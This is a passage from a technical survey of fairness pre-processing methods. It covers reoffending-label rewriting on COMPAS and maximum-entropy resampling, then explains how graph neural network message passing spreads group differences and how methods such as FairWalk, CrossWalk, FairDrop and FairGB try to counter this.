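The earlier version of the paper contains a more detailed analysis of the changes to the data, based on about 5,000 COMPAS records. Race and sex are protected together, with ε = 0.1 and a cap of 0.5 on expected distortion. The table gives the share of each group recorded as reoffending.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| African-American women | 39.3% | 39.3% |
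| White women | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| African-American men | 59.3% | 40.4% |
| White men | 43.0% | 40.4% |

The largest ratio between groups fell from 1.62 to 1.10. To achieve this, the method removed the reoffending label from almost a third of the African-American men who had one. The settings almost entirely prevented it from adding the label to others, so the rewritten data contain fewer reoffending labels overall.

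Whether this corrects the records or falsifies them depends on why the rates differed. Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, mention the criticism that such records come from arrests and that police watch some populations more closely than others. If so, some of the erased labels reflected policing more than conduct, but the method can't identify which ones because it uses only the penalties for changing records and the target ratio.

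The published settings don't quite match these results. Calmon and colleagues set the penalty for erasing a reoffending label at 2. With a cap of 0.5, the method could then erase at most a quarter of the African-American men's labels, so their reoffending rate could not fall below 44.5%. A penalty of 1 would fit the reported figures, and would also explain why they found no solution below an ε of about 0.2 when they lowered the cap to 0.25.

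Changes to features had side effects. The method sometimes moved young men recorded as reoffending into the middle age band. This raised the reoffending rate among middle-aged white men with one to three prior crimes, although the method had not changed anyone's label to reoffending. On Census Income, with ε = 0.15, high-income labels increased most among well-educated older women and among younger women with eight years of schooling. The reductions for men were much smaller.

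### What the reviewers questioned

The conference published four reviews of Calmon and colleagues' paper. Two reviewers objected that the comparison with learned representations was uninformative or unfair because of the lack of tuning. Another thought that learned representations were better on COMPAS, and that the loss of AUC was much bigger than the difference between logistic regression and a random forest. A practitioner might therefore question whether the loss is worth accepting, though all the differences in the plots amount to a few hundredths of AUC.

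One reviewer pointed out that the distortion cap holds only on average over the random draw, so a few people could see their records change drastically. A very high penalty on drastic changes largely prevents this, as it did on COMPAS, but the analyst has to anticipate those changes. The reviewers were also concerned about how to choose the penalties for each new dataset, and one asked for defaults or guidelines. Calmon and colleagues describe their own values as reasonable and leave the choice for other datasets to practitioners.

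The strongest theoretical objection was to the finite-sample guarantee. The version under review left m out of the formula, as did the preprint, which treated it as a constant. The reviewer noted that m at least doubles with each additional yes-or-no attribute, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially with the number of attributes. The published formula includes m and so shows this growth, but the problem remains unsolved.

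### Why it is limited to a few features

Computation grows even faster than the need for data as features are added. In the COMPAS test, the method has 72 kinds of people and 36 possible new records for each, which makes 2,592 unknown probabilities. Each further yes-or-no feature doubles both numbers and so quadruples the unknowns, and ten more would bring the total to about 2.7 billion. The published experiments ran in minutes on a laptop only because they used two or three features.

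In a short tutorial, Calmon and colleagues advise keeping the number of categories in each column low, and their software checks whether a solution exists before it continues. Users of the AIF360 version get less guidance. In *BiMi Sheets*, Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) could not find in its documentation which datasets it suits, what kinds of protected attributes it accepts or whether it guarantees fairness.

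Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon, three of the method's inventors, report in *Optimized Score Transformation for Consistent Fair Classification* (2019) that it does not scale beyond about five features. It was not competitive with a new method on a reduced version of Census Income, and they could not get reasonable results from it on other datasets. They also list it as needing no protected attribute for new people, although the 2017 formula for rewriting new records takes the group as an input.

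Their new method adjusts a classifier's scores instead of changing the records. It needs only one number per group to equalise the groups' average scores, however many features there are. A pre-processing version turns the adjusted scores into weights and trains a second model on the weighted records. The method depends on the classifier's scores being accurate probabilities, and applying a cut-off to the adjusted scores can bring back part of the gap between groups.

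### Maximum-entropy pre-processing

Celis, Keswani and Vishnoi (2019), in *Data preprocessing to mitigate bias*, also use a new distribution over all possible records, but they avoid listing those records. They draw an artificial training set from this single distribution instead of rewriting existing records.

The starting point, q, is a mixture of two distributions. One is uniform, giving every possible record the same probability, and the other comes from a version of reweighing that also gives both groups the same total weight. The uniform distribution's share of the mixture, C, was 0.5 in the main experiments. Both distributions have equal positive rates across groups, so q does too. The uniform distribution also covers plausible records that happen to be missing from the data.

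The mixture is some distance from the real data, so the next step pulls it back. Among all distributions in which each column has a chosen average, the method picks the one closest to q by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The averages usually come from the data, except that the analyst can set the group column to 50% to get equal numbers of men and women. With d yes-or-no columns x₁ to x_d, the solution has the form

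p(x) = q(x) × e^(λ₁x₁ + … + λ_dx_d) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is one unknown λ per column, so a table with 30 columns has 30 unknowns instead of one for each of its billion possible records.

Z is still a sum over all the possible records, but it can be computed without listing them all. For the uniform part of the mixture, the sum of e^(λ₁x₁ + … + λ_dx_d) over every record equals the product of (1 + e^(λᵢ)) over the columns i. The reweighted part is zero outside the dataset, so its sum only has to cover the records in the dataset. The running time therefore grows polynomially with the number of columns instead of exponentially.

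Celis and colleagues also prove that if the starting mixture treats the groups equally, the ratio of the lower to the higher positive rate in the final distribution is at least 1 − 8h/(C + 4h). Here h is the largest change, from the mixture to the final distribution, in the probability of having the positive label and belonging to a given group. For sex in a small version of COMPAS, h was about one percentage point and the guaranteed ratio was 0.85. On Census Income, h was about eight points and the guaranteed ratio was only 0.23, but the measured ratio was at least 0.97.

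They drew 10,000 artificial records at a time, trained a decision tree on them and tested it on held-out real records. The table shows the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions.

| Data and protected attribute | Method | Ratio | Accuracy | Seconds to process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Income, sex | none | 0.36 | 80% | – |
| | optimised pre-processing | 0.97 | 77% | 62 |
| | maximum entropy | 0.95 | 77% | 10 |
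| | reweighing | 0.85 | 78% | 0.16 |
| COMPAS (small), race | none | 0.75 | 66% | – |
| | optimised pre-processing | 0.85 | 58% | 25 |
| | maximum entropy | 0.96 | 65% | 2.5 |
| | reweighing | 0.96 | 65% | 0.04 |
| COMPAS (large), sex | none | 0.73 | 65% | – |
| | optimised pre-processing | could not run | – | – |
| | maximum entropy | 0.88 | 63% | 40 |
| | reweighing | 0.79 | 62% | 0.25 |

The small version of the COMPAS data has 144 possible records, and the large version has about 140 billion. Optimised pre-processing did well on Census Income, but the maximum entropy method was six to ten times faster and could handle the large version of COMPAS.

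Plain reweighing is the harder baseline to beat. On the small COMPAS data it matched maximum entropy and ran in a fraction of a second. Maximum entropy, the more complex method, did better on Census Income and on the large COMPAS data, where its accuracy with race as the protected attribute was 64%, against 41% for reweighing.

The artificial records don't correspond to real people, which Celis and colleagues count as an advantage for privacy. For the same reason, the method has no limit on how much each person's record changes, which is how optimised pre-processing protects individuals. This matters less here because new people's records stay as they are, so the method doesn't need their group membership. But the guarantee covers only the artificial data, and a model trained without the group column can reopen the gap in the way described above.

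Later methods handle much larger datasets, but for other definitions of fairness. *CausalPre* (2025) addresses causal fairness, which concerns the routes by which the protected attribute influences the outcome. On synthetic tables with 60 million records and 10 to 70 columns, its running time and memory use rose steadily with the number of columns, while an earlier causal method ran out of memory at 20 columns. It kept more than 99% of the original data's usefulness and reduced measured discrimination by over half on every table.

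## How message passing spreads group differences through a graph

The methods described so far work on tables. Many datasets also record connections between people, such as friendships or payments. A graph represents the people as nodes and the connections as edges, and each node has a list of features, like a row in a table. A common test case is Pokec, a Slovakian social network whose edges are friendships. Researchers also build graphs from tables. In the graph version of German Credit that Dong, Liu and colleagues (2022) use in *EDITS*, an edge joins two clients whose credit accounts are similar.

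Most fairness research on graphs concerns two tasks. Node classification predicts a label for each node, such as the field a user works in. Link prediction estimates how likely two unconnected nodes are to connect, and social networks use it to suggest new contacts.

A graph neural network (GNN) gives each node a representation, a list of numbers that starts out as the node's features. In each layer of the network, every node combines its own representation with those of its neighbours, a step called message passing. In a simple version of the graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the most popular designs, a layer computes

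new representation of node i = σ(W × average of the representations of i and its neighbours)

W is a matrix of learned weights, and σ is a fixed non-linear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Dai, Zhao and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* that after k layers a node's representation contains information from nodes up to k steps away. To classify a node, the model applies an ordinary classifier to its final representation. To score a link, the model typically multiplies the two nodes' representations number by number, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability.

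### When averaging separates the groups

Message passing makes connected nodes more alike, so its effect on fairness depends on which nodes are connected. People tend to connect with others like themselves, a pattern called homophily. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022) measure it in *FMP* as the share of edges that join two nodes from the same protected group. This share is about 95% in two samples of Pokec and 72% in a network of NBA basketball players.

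These shares need a baseline. If 90% of the nodes belonged to one group, random edges would stay within a group 82% of the time. The assortativity coefficient corrects for this:

assortativity = (observed share − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

The measure of how strongly edges favour nodes in the same group is 1 if every edge stays within a group and 0 if edges form regardless of group. Chen, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-Aware Graph Neural Networks*, write that 0 means every edge crosses between groups, but their formula gives −1 in that case for two groups of the same size.

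To see what averaging does, suppose each node has one feature, with a mean of +1 in one group and −1 in the other and a standard deviation of 1 in both. The means are 2 standard deviations apart, and someone who guessed each person's group from the sign of the feature would be wrong 16% of the time. Now replace each node's value with the average of ten neighbours' values, where each neighbour has a 90% chance of belonging to the node's own group:

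1. The first group's mean becomes 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and the other's becomes −0.8, so the difference falls from 2 to 1.6.
2. A single neighbour's value has a variance of 1 + 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 1.36. The 1 is the variation within groups, and the rest comes from not knowing which group the neighbour belongs to.
3. Averaging ten neighbours divides the variance by ten, which gives 0.136, or a standard deviation of about 0.37.
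4. The means are now 1.6/0.37, or about 4.3, standard deviations apart.

The variation within each group shrank much more than the difference between the groups, so guessing a node's group from the sign is now wrong less than 2% of the time. This result depends heavily on the mix of groups among a node's neighbours.

| Neighbours from own group | Difference in means | Standard deviation | Separation |
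|---|---|---|---|
| before averaging | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.43 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.37 | 4.3 |

When each node has ten neighbours, averaging makes the groups easier to tell apart once the share of neighbours from a node's own group passes about 71%. It also does so when that share is far below 50%, because a node's group is just as easy to identify when most of its neighbours come from the other group.

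Jiang and colleagues prove a general version for a layer like the GCN's. Averaging strengthens the link between representations and group if

(difference in means after ÷ difference before)² × number of values averaged > 1

In the example this is 0.8² × 10 = 6.4. Their condition leaves out the random variation in each node's mix of neighbours, so it puts the threshold for ten neighbours at 66% instead of 71%. With 100 neighbours their threshold falls to 55%, so a well-connected graph needs only slight homophily to reach it.

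Averaging also makes GNNs useful because, when connected nodes tend to share a label, it reduces noise in the features that predict the label. But in the real networks Jiang and colleagues studied, neighbours belonged to the same protected group more often than they shared a label.

Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *BeMap*, found the effect in one of the Pokec samples. They trained a GCN and an otherwise identical neural network without message passing to predict users' labels, leaving the protected attribute out of the inputs. They then froze the first layer of each and trained a logistic regression to predict the protected attribute from its output. With the ordinary network's output, the regression put everyone in the larger group. With the GCN's output, it was much more accurate for people whose neighbours came mostly from the smaller group.

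*Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) adds that the effect can build up over several layers. In the worked example, a second round of averaging would raise the separation to about 6.7 if the neighbours' averages were independent, but friends often have friends in common, so the averages may overlap. *FairSIN* (2024) uses a similar analysis to derive two kinds of remedy, which either make each node's neighbours more mixed or bring the groups' features closer together before message passing.

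### Attribute bias and structural bias

Dong and colleagues ran two simulations to separate the effects of features and edges. Each had 1,000 nodes, half men and half women, with two features per node. They compared the groups' feature distributions before and after GCN message passing.

In the first simulation, the features were biased but the edges were not. Each feature had a mean of 1.5 for men and −1.5 for women, and every pair of nodes had a 0.2% chance of an edge regardless of sex. Message passing brought the feature distributions for men and women closer together.

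In the second simulation, both features had the same distribution for men and women, but the edges were biased. Dong and colleagues added up each node's two features, then put the men with the highest totals in one community, the same number of women with the lowest totals in another, and everyone else in a third. The chance of an edge between two nodes was 5% within each of the first two communities, 1% within the third, and 0.02% between the third and either of the others. After message passing, the men's and women's feature distributions differed.

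This happened because edges depended on features as well as sex. If they had depended only on sex, men and women with the same average features would also have had the same neighbour averages. Instead, the highest-scoring men averaged with one another and stayed high, while the lowest-scoring women did the same and stayed low. The remaining men and women formed a mixed third community, where the men initially scored lower than the women, which kept the overall distributions equal. Averaging within that community removed most of this offsetting difference.

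Dong and colleagues call a difference between the groups' original feature distributions attribute bias, and a difference after message passing structural bias. They measure both with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance that values have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. For one feature and two groups of equal size, you can sort each group's values and average the gaps at each rank. In the earlier example of five men's and five women's test scores, the gaps were 20, 16, 12, 12 and 8 points, so the distance is 13.6 points. With M features,

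attribute bias = (1/M) × Σ W(X⁰ₘ, X¹ₘ), summed over the features m

Here X⁰ₘ and X¹ₘ are the normalised values of feature m in the two groups, and W is the Wasserstein distance. For structural bias, the features X first pass through the graph:

R = (β₁P + β₂P² + … + β_H P^H) X

structural bias = (1/M) × Σ W(R⁰ₘ, R¹ₘ)

Multiplying by P replaces each node's value with a blend of its own value and its neighbours' values. Multiplying by P² does this twice, and so on up to H steps. The weights β normally fall with distance, so closer nodes count more. Neither measure needs labels or a trained model, so a developer can calculate both before choosing a GNN. The EDITS algorithm changes features and edges to reduce both measures.

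The Wasserstein distance doesn't reflect how spread out the values are within each group. In the worked example it falls from 2 to 1.6, even though the groups become much easier to tell apart, and a model can undo the shrinkage by giving the feature a larger weight. The measures also treat each feature separately, so a combination of features can distinguish the groups even when the distance is zero for every feature, as in the earlier example of men with matching scores on two tests. Dong and colleagues argue that nothing distinguishes the groups in that case. In all six real networks they measured, they found more structural than attribute bias, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the size of the structural one depends on the β weights.

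In *FairProp*, Kariotakis and Konar (2026) prove an upper limit on the gap between the groups' average predicted scores in node classification. The limit rises with the distance between the groups' average representations, the spread within each group and the size of the final layer's weights. In the worked example, averaging would lower this limit if the weights stayed the same. But a model trained on the averaged feature would probably use larger weights because the feature is less noisy.

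### Why methods for tables don't carry over unchanged

Methods for tables treat each record as independent. *Fairness Amidst Non-IID Graph Data* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2022) points out that in a graph, a change to one node affects its neighbours. Reweighing changes how much a node's own prediction error counts in training, but the node's features still enter its neighbours' averages with the same weight as before. Resampling is harder to apply to a graph, because deleting a node also removes it from those averages, and the method for tables doesn't specify which edges a copied node should have.

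Deleting or repairing features leaves the edges in place. If 95% of friendships stay within a region, a model can often infer a person's region from their friends' features, even after the region column is deleted. Total repair, which aims to make all of a person's features jointly independent of their group, may not be enough either. In the second simulation, the features started out jointly independent of group, and message passing still produced a difference between groups.

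Many graphs also have few labelled nodes, but reweighing and relabelling need labels to calculate each group's base rate. Suppose 100 nodes have labels, 20 of them belong to the smaller group and two of those 20 are positive. If one of the two were negative instead, reweighing would roughly double the weight on the other.

In the transductive setting, the nodes that the model will classify are already in the graph during training, and they influence the model through message passing even though they have no labels. Kamiran and Calders could pre-process their training records and leave the test records alone, but a developer who edits a whole graph also edits the data of the people whose labels the model will predict.

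### Fairness of predicted links

A predicted link involves two people, who may belong to different groups, so the demographic parity gap needs a new definition. Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Dyadic Fairness*, proposed that a predicted link should be independent of the protected attribute. The usual measure compares two kinds of pair:

dyadic parity gap = |average predicted probability for same-group pairs − average for cross-group pairs|

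The equal opportunity version makes the same comparison among pairs that really do have a link.

Mattos, Lina and Silva (2025), in *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier*, object that this measure combines pairs that should stay separate. Suppose a professional network gives a 30% probability to links between two men, 10% to links between two women and 20% to links between a man and a woman. If there are as many pairs of men as pairs of women, the same-group average is 20% and the gap is zero. The network would still be three times as likely to recommend two men to each other as two women.

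The dyadic gap also ignores the order of the suggestions, although users mostly look at the first few. Mattos and colleagues therefore use a measure from research on rankings. For each position k, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the mix of pair types in the first k suggestions with the mix in the original graph. It then averages these divergences with weights of 1/log₂(k + 1), so the first position has a weight of 1, the third 0.5 and the tenth 0.29.

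Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (*Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, 2026) repeated the experiments and confirmed that a model can have a small dyadic gap and still rank some pair types systematically lower. They first had to correct the published code, which took its target mix from the nodes' labels instead of from the pairs. They also caution that matching the original graph only shows that a model hasn't amplified the existing pattern. If women have historically been shut out of men's professional circles, a model that preserved this exactly would get a perfect score.

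Marey, Viard and Laclau (2026) argue in *k-hop Fairness* that fairness also depends on where in the graph the new links appear. A model that has to suggest more cross-group links and stay accurate will choose the most likely ones, which are in places where the groups already mix. These links don't help people in segregated clusters, whose friends and friends' friends all belong to the same group.

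The k-hop gap measures fairness separately at each distance k in the graph. For each person, it averages the predicted link probabilities over all nodes exactly k steps away, counting nodes outside a chosen group as zero. This average is the person's exposure to that group at distance k. Averaging these exposures within each group of people gives that group's exposure, and the k-hop gap is the largest difference between two groups in their exposure to the same group.

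Marey and colleagues also calculated the bias in the existing links. In the graphs they present, it was largest between direct neighbours, but a network of political blogs also had a large bias between nodes four steps apart. Link prediction models tended to have the largest gaps at the distances where the graph was already most biased.

Adjusting the models' predictions reduced the gap at the chosen distance. At one step this didn't affect accuracy, but it only changes the scores of existing links, which a recommender has no reason to suggest. At two steps, the closest distance at which a network can suggest someone new, the adjustment could reduce accuracy substantially. The method also ignores node features and needs the exact distance between every pair of nodes, which makes it hard to use on large networks.

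Balancing direct neighbours may also not be enough because graphs can have structural biases other than homophily. Marey, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily*, generated many artificial graphs with controlled structures. They found that the fairness of predicted links was strongly correlated with the graph's structure, and that existing fairness methods remained sensitive to these other biases.

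## Weighting and sampling nodes, edges and random walks

A developer can weight or resample only the rows of a table, but in a graph they can weight the nodes in the training loss, the steps of random walks, or the edges that carry messages.

### Weighting the labelled nodes

The simplest way to use reweighing on a graph is to calculate the usual weights from the labelled nodes and multiply each node's loss by its weight:

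loss = (1/N) × Σ W(sᵢ, yᵢ) × ℓᵢ, summed over the N labelled nodes i

Weighting labelled nodes in the loss does not change message passing. If a node has eight neighbours from its own group and two from the other, its representation blends all ten in the same proportions whatever its weight, including neighbours that have no label and therefore no weight. The weights can still help, because the network may learn to rely less on features that differ between the groups, but their effect may fade if the network is large enough to fit every labelled node.

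In *Rethinking Fair Graph Neural Networks from Re-balancing*, Li and Liu (2024; not the Li and Liu behind the influence-based weights) tested a simpler weight, N divided by the number of labelled nodes with the same group and label. Among the ten job applicants, each hired man gets a weight of 2.5, each hired woman 5, each rejected woman 3.3 and the rejected man 10. All four combinations of sex and outcome then have the same total weight, so both sexes have a weighted base rate of 50%, compared with 60% under reweighing.

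They also tested over-sampling, which copies nodes until every combination has as many nodes as the largest one. Each copy gets the same edges as the original. If edges carry messages both ways, the copy also sends its features to the original's neighbours, so copying a node, unlike weighting it, changes other nodes' representations.

A developer can calculate the weights or make the copies once, before training. Li and Liu's own method, FairGB, starts with a warm-up period of ordinary training and then rebalances the data in every epoch (pass through the training data). For each labelled node, it picks a partner at random in one of two ways:

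- a node with the same label from the other group;
- a node with the other label from the same group.

FairGB then creates a new node whose features and label blend those of the two, in random proportions λ and 1 − λ. It samples the new node's neighbours from a blend of the two neighbourhoods in the same proportions, drawing as many as a typical node has. A setting η, usually one half, gives the share of partners chosen by the second rule.

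Counting each new node as half of each parent shows why this balances the data. Under the first rule, the six hired applicants produce six blends, equivalent to three hired men and three hired women, and the four rejected applicants produce four, equivalent to two rejected men and two rejected women. Reweighing gives the same totals. The second rule gives both sexes a base rate of 50%. Li and Liu prove that group and label are independent under either rule, but their proof treats the rules separately, and independence can fail when the rules are combined. If one group has 80 of 100 nodes and 60 nodes are positive, using each rule half the time leaves base rates of about 54% in the larger group and 57% in the smaller.

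FairGB also weights the loss for each combination of group and label according to the size of its gradients. It measures the loss gradient at the model's output for each node, which grows as the predicted probability gets further from the label, and adds up the sizes within each combination. The weight is the total for all combinations divided by the combination's own total. Suppose one combination has 400 nodes with an average gradient size of 0.1 and another has 50 with an average of 0.4. Their totals are 40 and 20, so the small one gets twice the weight of the large one, whereas weighting by counts would give it eight times the weight. A small combination that the model predicts badly therefore gets less extra weight than one of the same size that it predicts well.

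Li and Liu tested these methods with GraphSAGE, a GNN that can sample each node's neighbours. In all three graphs, edges join people with similar records. Each cell shows accuracy, then the demographic parity gap in points, averaged over ten runs.

| Data and protected attribute | GraphSAGE alone | Weighting | Over-sampling | FairGB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit, sex | 71.8%, 28.2 | 70.4%, 4.8 | 70.0%, 4.0 | 70.8%, 2.2 |
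| Bail, race | 88.6%, 3.8 | 87.2%, 0.7 | 89.4%, 1.7 | 92.6%, 0.8 |
| Credit Defaulter, age | 75.8%, 15.9 | 75.2%, 4.6 | 79.1%, 3.9 | 79.4%, 1.6 |

The simple methods did surprisingly well. On all three graphs they had smaller gaps than four methods designed for fair GNNs.

However, much of FairGB's fairness improvement on German Credit probably comes from approving more people, since a model that approves almost everyone has almost no gap between groups. Li and Liu also report the F1 score, which equals 2 × (correct positives) / (2 × correct positives + mistakes). The number of people the model correctly rejected can be calculated from F1 and accuracy. FairGB's F1 of 82.6 implies that it correctly identified only about 1.5 of the roughly 30 bad risks in every 100 clients, compared with 11.5 for plain GraphSAGE. On Credit Defaulter, the number of correctly identified defaulters fell from about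 12.6 to 7.4 per 100. Bail was the only dataset on which FairGB also clearly predicted better, with its AUC rising from 92.1% to 96.2%.

Mixing and weighting, the two parts of FairGB, help in different situations. On Bail, which has only 100 labelled nodes, mixing alone reached an AUC of 97.1%, while weights alone reached 91.1%, probably because the model overfitted the few heavily weighted nodes. On Credit Defaulter, which has 4,000 labelled nodes, weights alone gave better accuracy than mixing alone (78.2% against 74.5%). In the same tests, FairGB's gap on Credit Defaulter was 3.3 points instead of the 1.6 in the main results, and Li and Liu don't explain the difference.

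### Steering random walks

Some models learn from random walks instead of message passing. DeepWalk and node2vec repeatedly start at a node, move from neighbour to neighbour and record the sequence. They then train a small neural network to give each node an embedding, a list of numbers that helps to predict which nodes appear near it in the walks. Nodes that often appear together get similar embeddings. If walks rarely cross between two groups, the embeddings of those groups become less similar.

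FairWalk, which Rahman, Surma and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwalk*, built on node2vec, changes how the walk chooses its next step. It first picks one of the groups present among the current node's neighbours, with equal probability, and then picks a neighbour from that group at random:

P(u → v) = 1 / (groups among u's neighbours) × 1 / (u's neighbours in v's group)

At a node with eight neighbours from its own group and two from the other, an ordinary random walk picks each neighbour with probability 10%, so it leaves the group 20% of the time. FairWalk picks each same-group neighbour with probability 6.25% and each of the other two with probability 25%, so it leaves the group half the time.

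Rahman and colleagues used the embeddings to recommend friends to Instagram users in London (53,902 users) and Los Angeles (82,607). They inferred sex and race from profile pictures with a commercial face-analysis service, which makes errors. With ordinary node2vec, minority users were about as under-represented in the recommendations as in existing friendships. To measure bias, the researchers mainly calculated the share of possible pairs recommended for each pair type, such as man–woman, and took the variance of these shares. FairWalk cut this variance by 61% for sex and 68% for race in Los Angeles, and by 91% for sex and 61% for race in London. Variance uses squared differences, so the typical difference between pair types fell less, by 38% to 70%.

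FairWalk has no effect at a node whose neighbours all belong to its own group. If only one member of a small group has links outside it, a FairWalk that starts elsewhere in the group behaves like an ordinary random walk until it reaches that member.

CrossWalk, which Khajehnejad, Khajehnejad and colleagues (2021), in *CrossWalk*, designed to fix this, also steers walks towards the group's boundary. It first runs ordinary walks from every node v and records m(v), the share of visited nodes that belong to other groups. It then gives each edge from v to u a new weight:

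- if u is in the same group: (1 − α) × m(u)^p / (sum of m(z)^p over v's neighbours z in that group);
- if u is in another group: α × m(u)^p / (R × the same sum over v's neighbours in u's group).

R is the number of other groups among v's neighbours, and α is the probability of leaving the group. A larger p steers the walk more strongly towards the boundary. These formulas assume the original edges have equal weights. If no walk from any of a node's neighbours reached another group, the sums are zero and the formula is undefined, so an implementation needs a fallback.

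Suppose one of the example node's eight same-group neighbours is close to the boundary, with m = 0.4, while the other seven have m = 0.1. Both neighbours from the other group have the same m, and p is 2.

| Rule | Same-group neighbour near the boundary | Each other same-group neighbour | Each neighbour from the other group | Chance of leaving the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary walk | 10% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
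| FairWalk | 6.25% | 6.25% | 25% | 50% |
| CrossWalk, α = 0.5 | 34.8% | 2.2% | 25% | 50% |
| CrossWalk, α = 0.1 | 62.6% | 3.9% | 5% | 10% |

As the last row shows, if α is below the share of a node's neighbours in other groups, CrossWalk makes the walk leave the node's group less often than before. Khajehnejad and colleagues therefore recommend a larger α for graphs with more connections between groups.

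A single α may not suit both groups. One of the networks used to test CrossWalk has 344 students aged 20 and 97 aged 18 or 19. On average, about 11% of an older student's friendships are with the younger group, while about 63% of a younger student's are with the older group. Setting α to 0.5, as in some of the tests on this network, makes walks leave the older group more often and the younger group less often. FairWalk has the same effect when there are two groups, so any advantage of CrossWalk at this setting comes from how it steers walks within a group.

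One test used the embeddings to choose 40 people from whom to spread information through a network, then compared the share of each group that the information reached. CrossWalk reduced the difference between groups much more than FairWalk did, with a very small loss in total reach. On a network of 3,560 Twitter users, FairWalk increased the difference between political groups compared with DeepWalk, while CrossWalk reduced it and reached more people.

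FairWalk did better in a later test by other researchers. *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used the embeddings to classify nodes in seven graphs. Each cell gives the AUC, then the demographic parity gap in points, averaged over three runs.

| Graph | DeepWalk | FairWalk | CrossWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 66.5%, 5.5 | 64.9%, 0.6 | 59.0%, 1.8 |
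| Pokec-n | 61.9%, 5.9 | 61.5%, 0.3 | 63.0%, 0.2 |
| German Credit | 56.9%, 10.4 | 54.1%, 3.4 | 51.4%, 0.4 |
| Credit Defaulter | 53.6%, 6.7 | 55.5%, 6.2 | 54.5%, 6.4 |
| Recidivism | 87.2%, 6.5 | 72.1%, 4.7 | 82.9%, 5.1 |
| AMiner-S (co-authors) | 73.6%, 6.8 | 65.4%, 3.1 | 64.4%, 3.6 |
| AMiner-L (co-authors) | 82.7%, 6.4 | 88.7%, 4.3 | 89.7%, 5.6 |

Both methods narrowed the gap on every graph, and FairWalk had the smaller gap on five of the seven. But CrossWalk's small gap on German Credit came from a model with an AUC of about 50%, which is no better than guessing. On Recidivism, FairWalk narrowed the gap by less than two points while lowering AUC by 15 points. Embeddings of this kind also ignore node features. As Dong and colleagues point out, this keeps out any bias in the features but discards useful information.

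### Dropping edges

FairDrop works for both message passing and random walks, because it changes the graph itself. Spinelli, Scardapane and colleagues (2021), in *FairDrop*, adapted randomised response, a survey technique in which chance decides whether a person answers a sensitive question truthfully. Here chance decides which edges stay:

- keep an edge between different groups with probability ½ + δ;
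- keep an edge within a group with probability ½ − δ.

With δ = 0, the method is ordinary edge dropout, which removes half the edges at random. With δ = ½, it keeps every edge between groups and drops every edge within them.

With δ = 0.25, the example node keeps on average 2 of its 8 same-group neighbours and 1.5 of the other 2, which raises the other group's share from 20% to about 43%. With δ = 0.3, it keeps on average 1.6 neighbours from each group. Nodes with few neighbours can lose all of them. At δ = 0.25, this happens 42% of the time to a node with only three neighbours, all from its own group.

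FairDrop also works less well when few edges connect different groups. If 95% of edges stay within a group, as in the Pokec networks when region is the protected attribute, setting δ = 0.25 lowers that share only to about 86%. Balancing the edges within and between groups would take δ = 0.45 and leave fewer than a tenth of all edges.

Training uses a new random copy of the graph in each epoch, or for each batch of random walks, so no edge is permanently removed. If the trained model then makes predictions on the full graph, the example node again has eight neighbours from its own group and two from the other. When there are several protected attributes, Spinelli and colleagues suggest making a separate copy for each attribute and alternating between the copies.

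The FairDrop experiments on link prediction used δ = 0.25 and networks of scientific papers, with a paper's topic as the protected attribute. Topic is a convenient stand-in, but a paper usually has good reason to cite work on its own topic. On Cora, which has 2,810 papers, a GCN had an accuracy of 81.0% and a dyadic parity gap of 53.5 points. Ordinary edge dropout raised both, to 82.4% and 56.4 points. FairDrop matched that accuracy with a gap of 52.9 points, which is 0.6 below the plain GCN's and well within the variation between runs.

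The improvement was larger for a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour. Its gap fell from 54.9 to 48.9 points on Cora and from 42.3 to 37.4 on PubMed, a larger network. FairAdj, which learns new edge weights, cut the gap on Cora to 32.3 points, but its accuracy was only 71.8%. It also took 41 seconds to train, while FairDrop took 2.

FairDrop had a clearer effect on embeddings. Spinelli and colleagues trained neural networks to guess a person's group from a node2vec embedding. In a network of authors from five continents, the guesses were right 74% of the time with FairWalk and 34% with FairDrop, compared with 20% for random guessing. Link prediction accuracy was 93.5% with FairWalk and 88.1% with FairDrop. In a Facebook network, FairDrop reduced the accuracy of guessing a user's sex to 50%, no better than chance. But when the classifier received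 the embeddings of two connected users, it identified their sexes with 99% accuracy. This may be because the same person appears in many edges, so a classifier can memorise the embedding.

Researchers disagree about whether these methods count as pre-processing. Chen and colleagues class FairDrop as pre-processing, although it samples a new graph in every epoch. They class FairWalk and CrossWalk as in-training methods, although both fix their transition rules before training starts. Li and Liu class both as pre-processing.

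### Sampling neighbours

Large GNNs often can't process every neighbour of every node, so models such as GraphSAGE average a few neighbours chosen at random. Changing each neighbour's probability of being chosen can balance the groups without deleting anything from the graph.

*FairSample* (2024) starts from a limit on how far the groups' average scores can differ. For a GCN without the non-linear function, Cong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *FairSample*, prove that the limit depends on the size of the model's weights, the spread of the features, and the product of two differences:

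- the difference between the groups' average features;
- the difference between two probabilities: that a random walk which starts in a group ends there, and that a walk which starts outside the group ends there.

If every node in a two-group graph had the same mix of neighbours as the example node, the second difference would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for a single step. With balanced neighbours it would be zero, so the product would also be zero, but the term for the spread of the features would remain.

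FairSample has one step before training and one during it. Before training, it adds edges between nodes that have the same label but belong to different groups and are at most two hops apart. Because few nodes have labels, it first predicts labels for the others with a GCN and keeps the predictions with confidence above 80%.

During training, a sampler chooses neighbours for each node. Its score for a neighbour v of node u is

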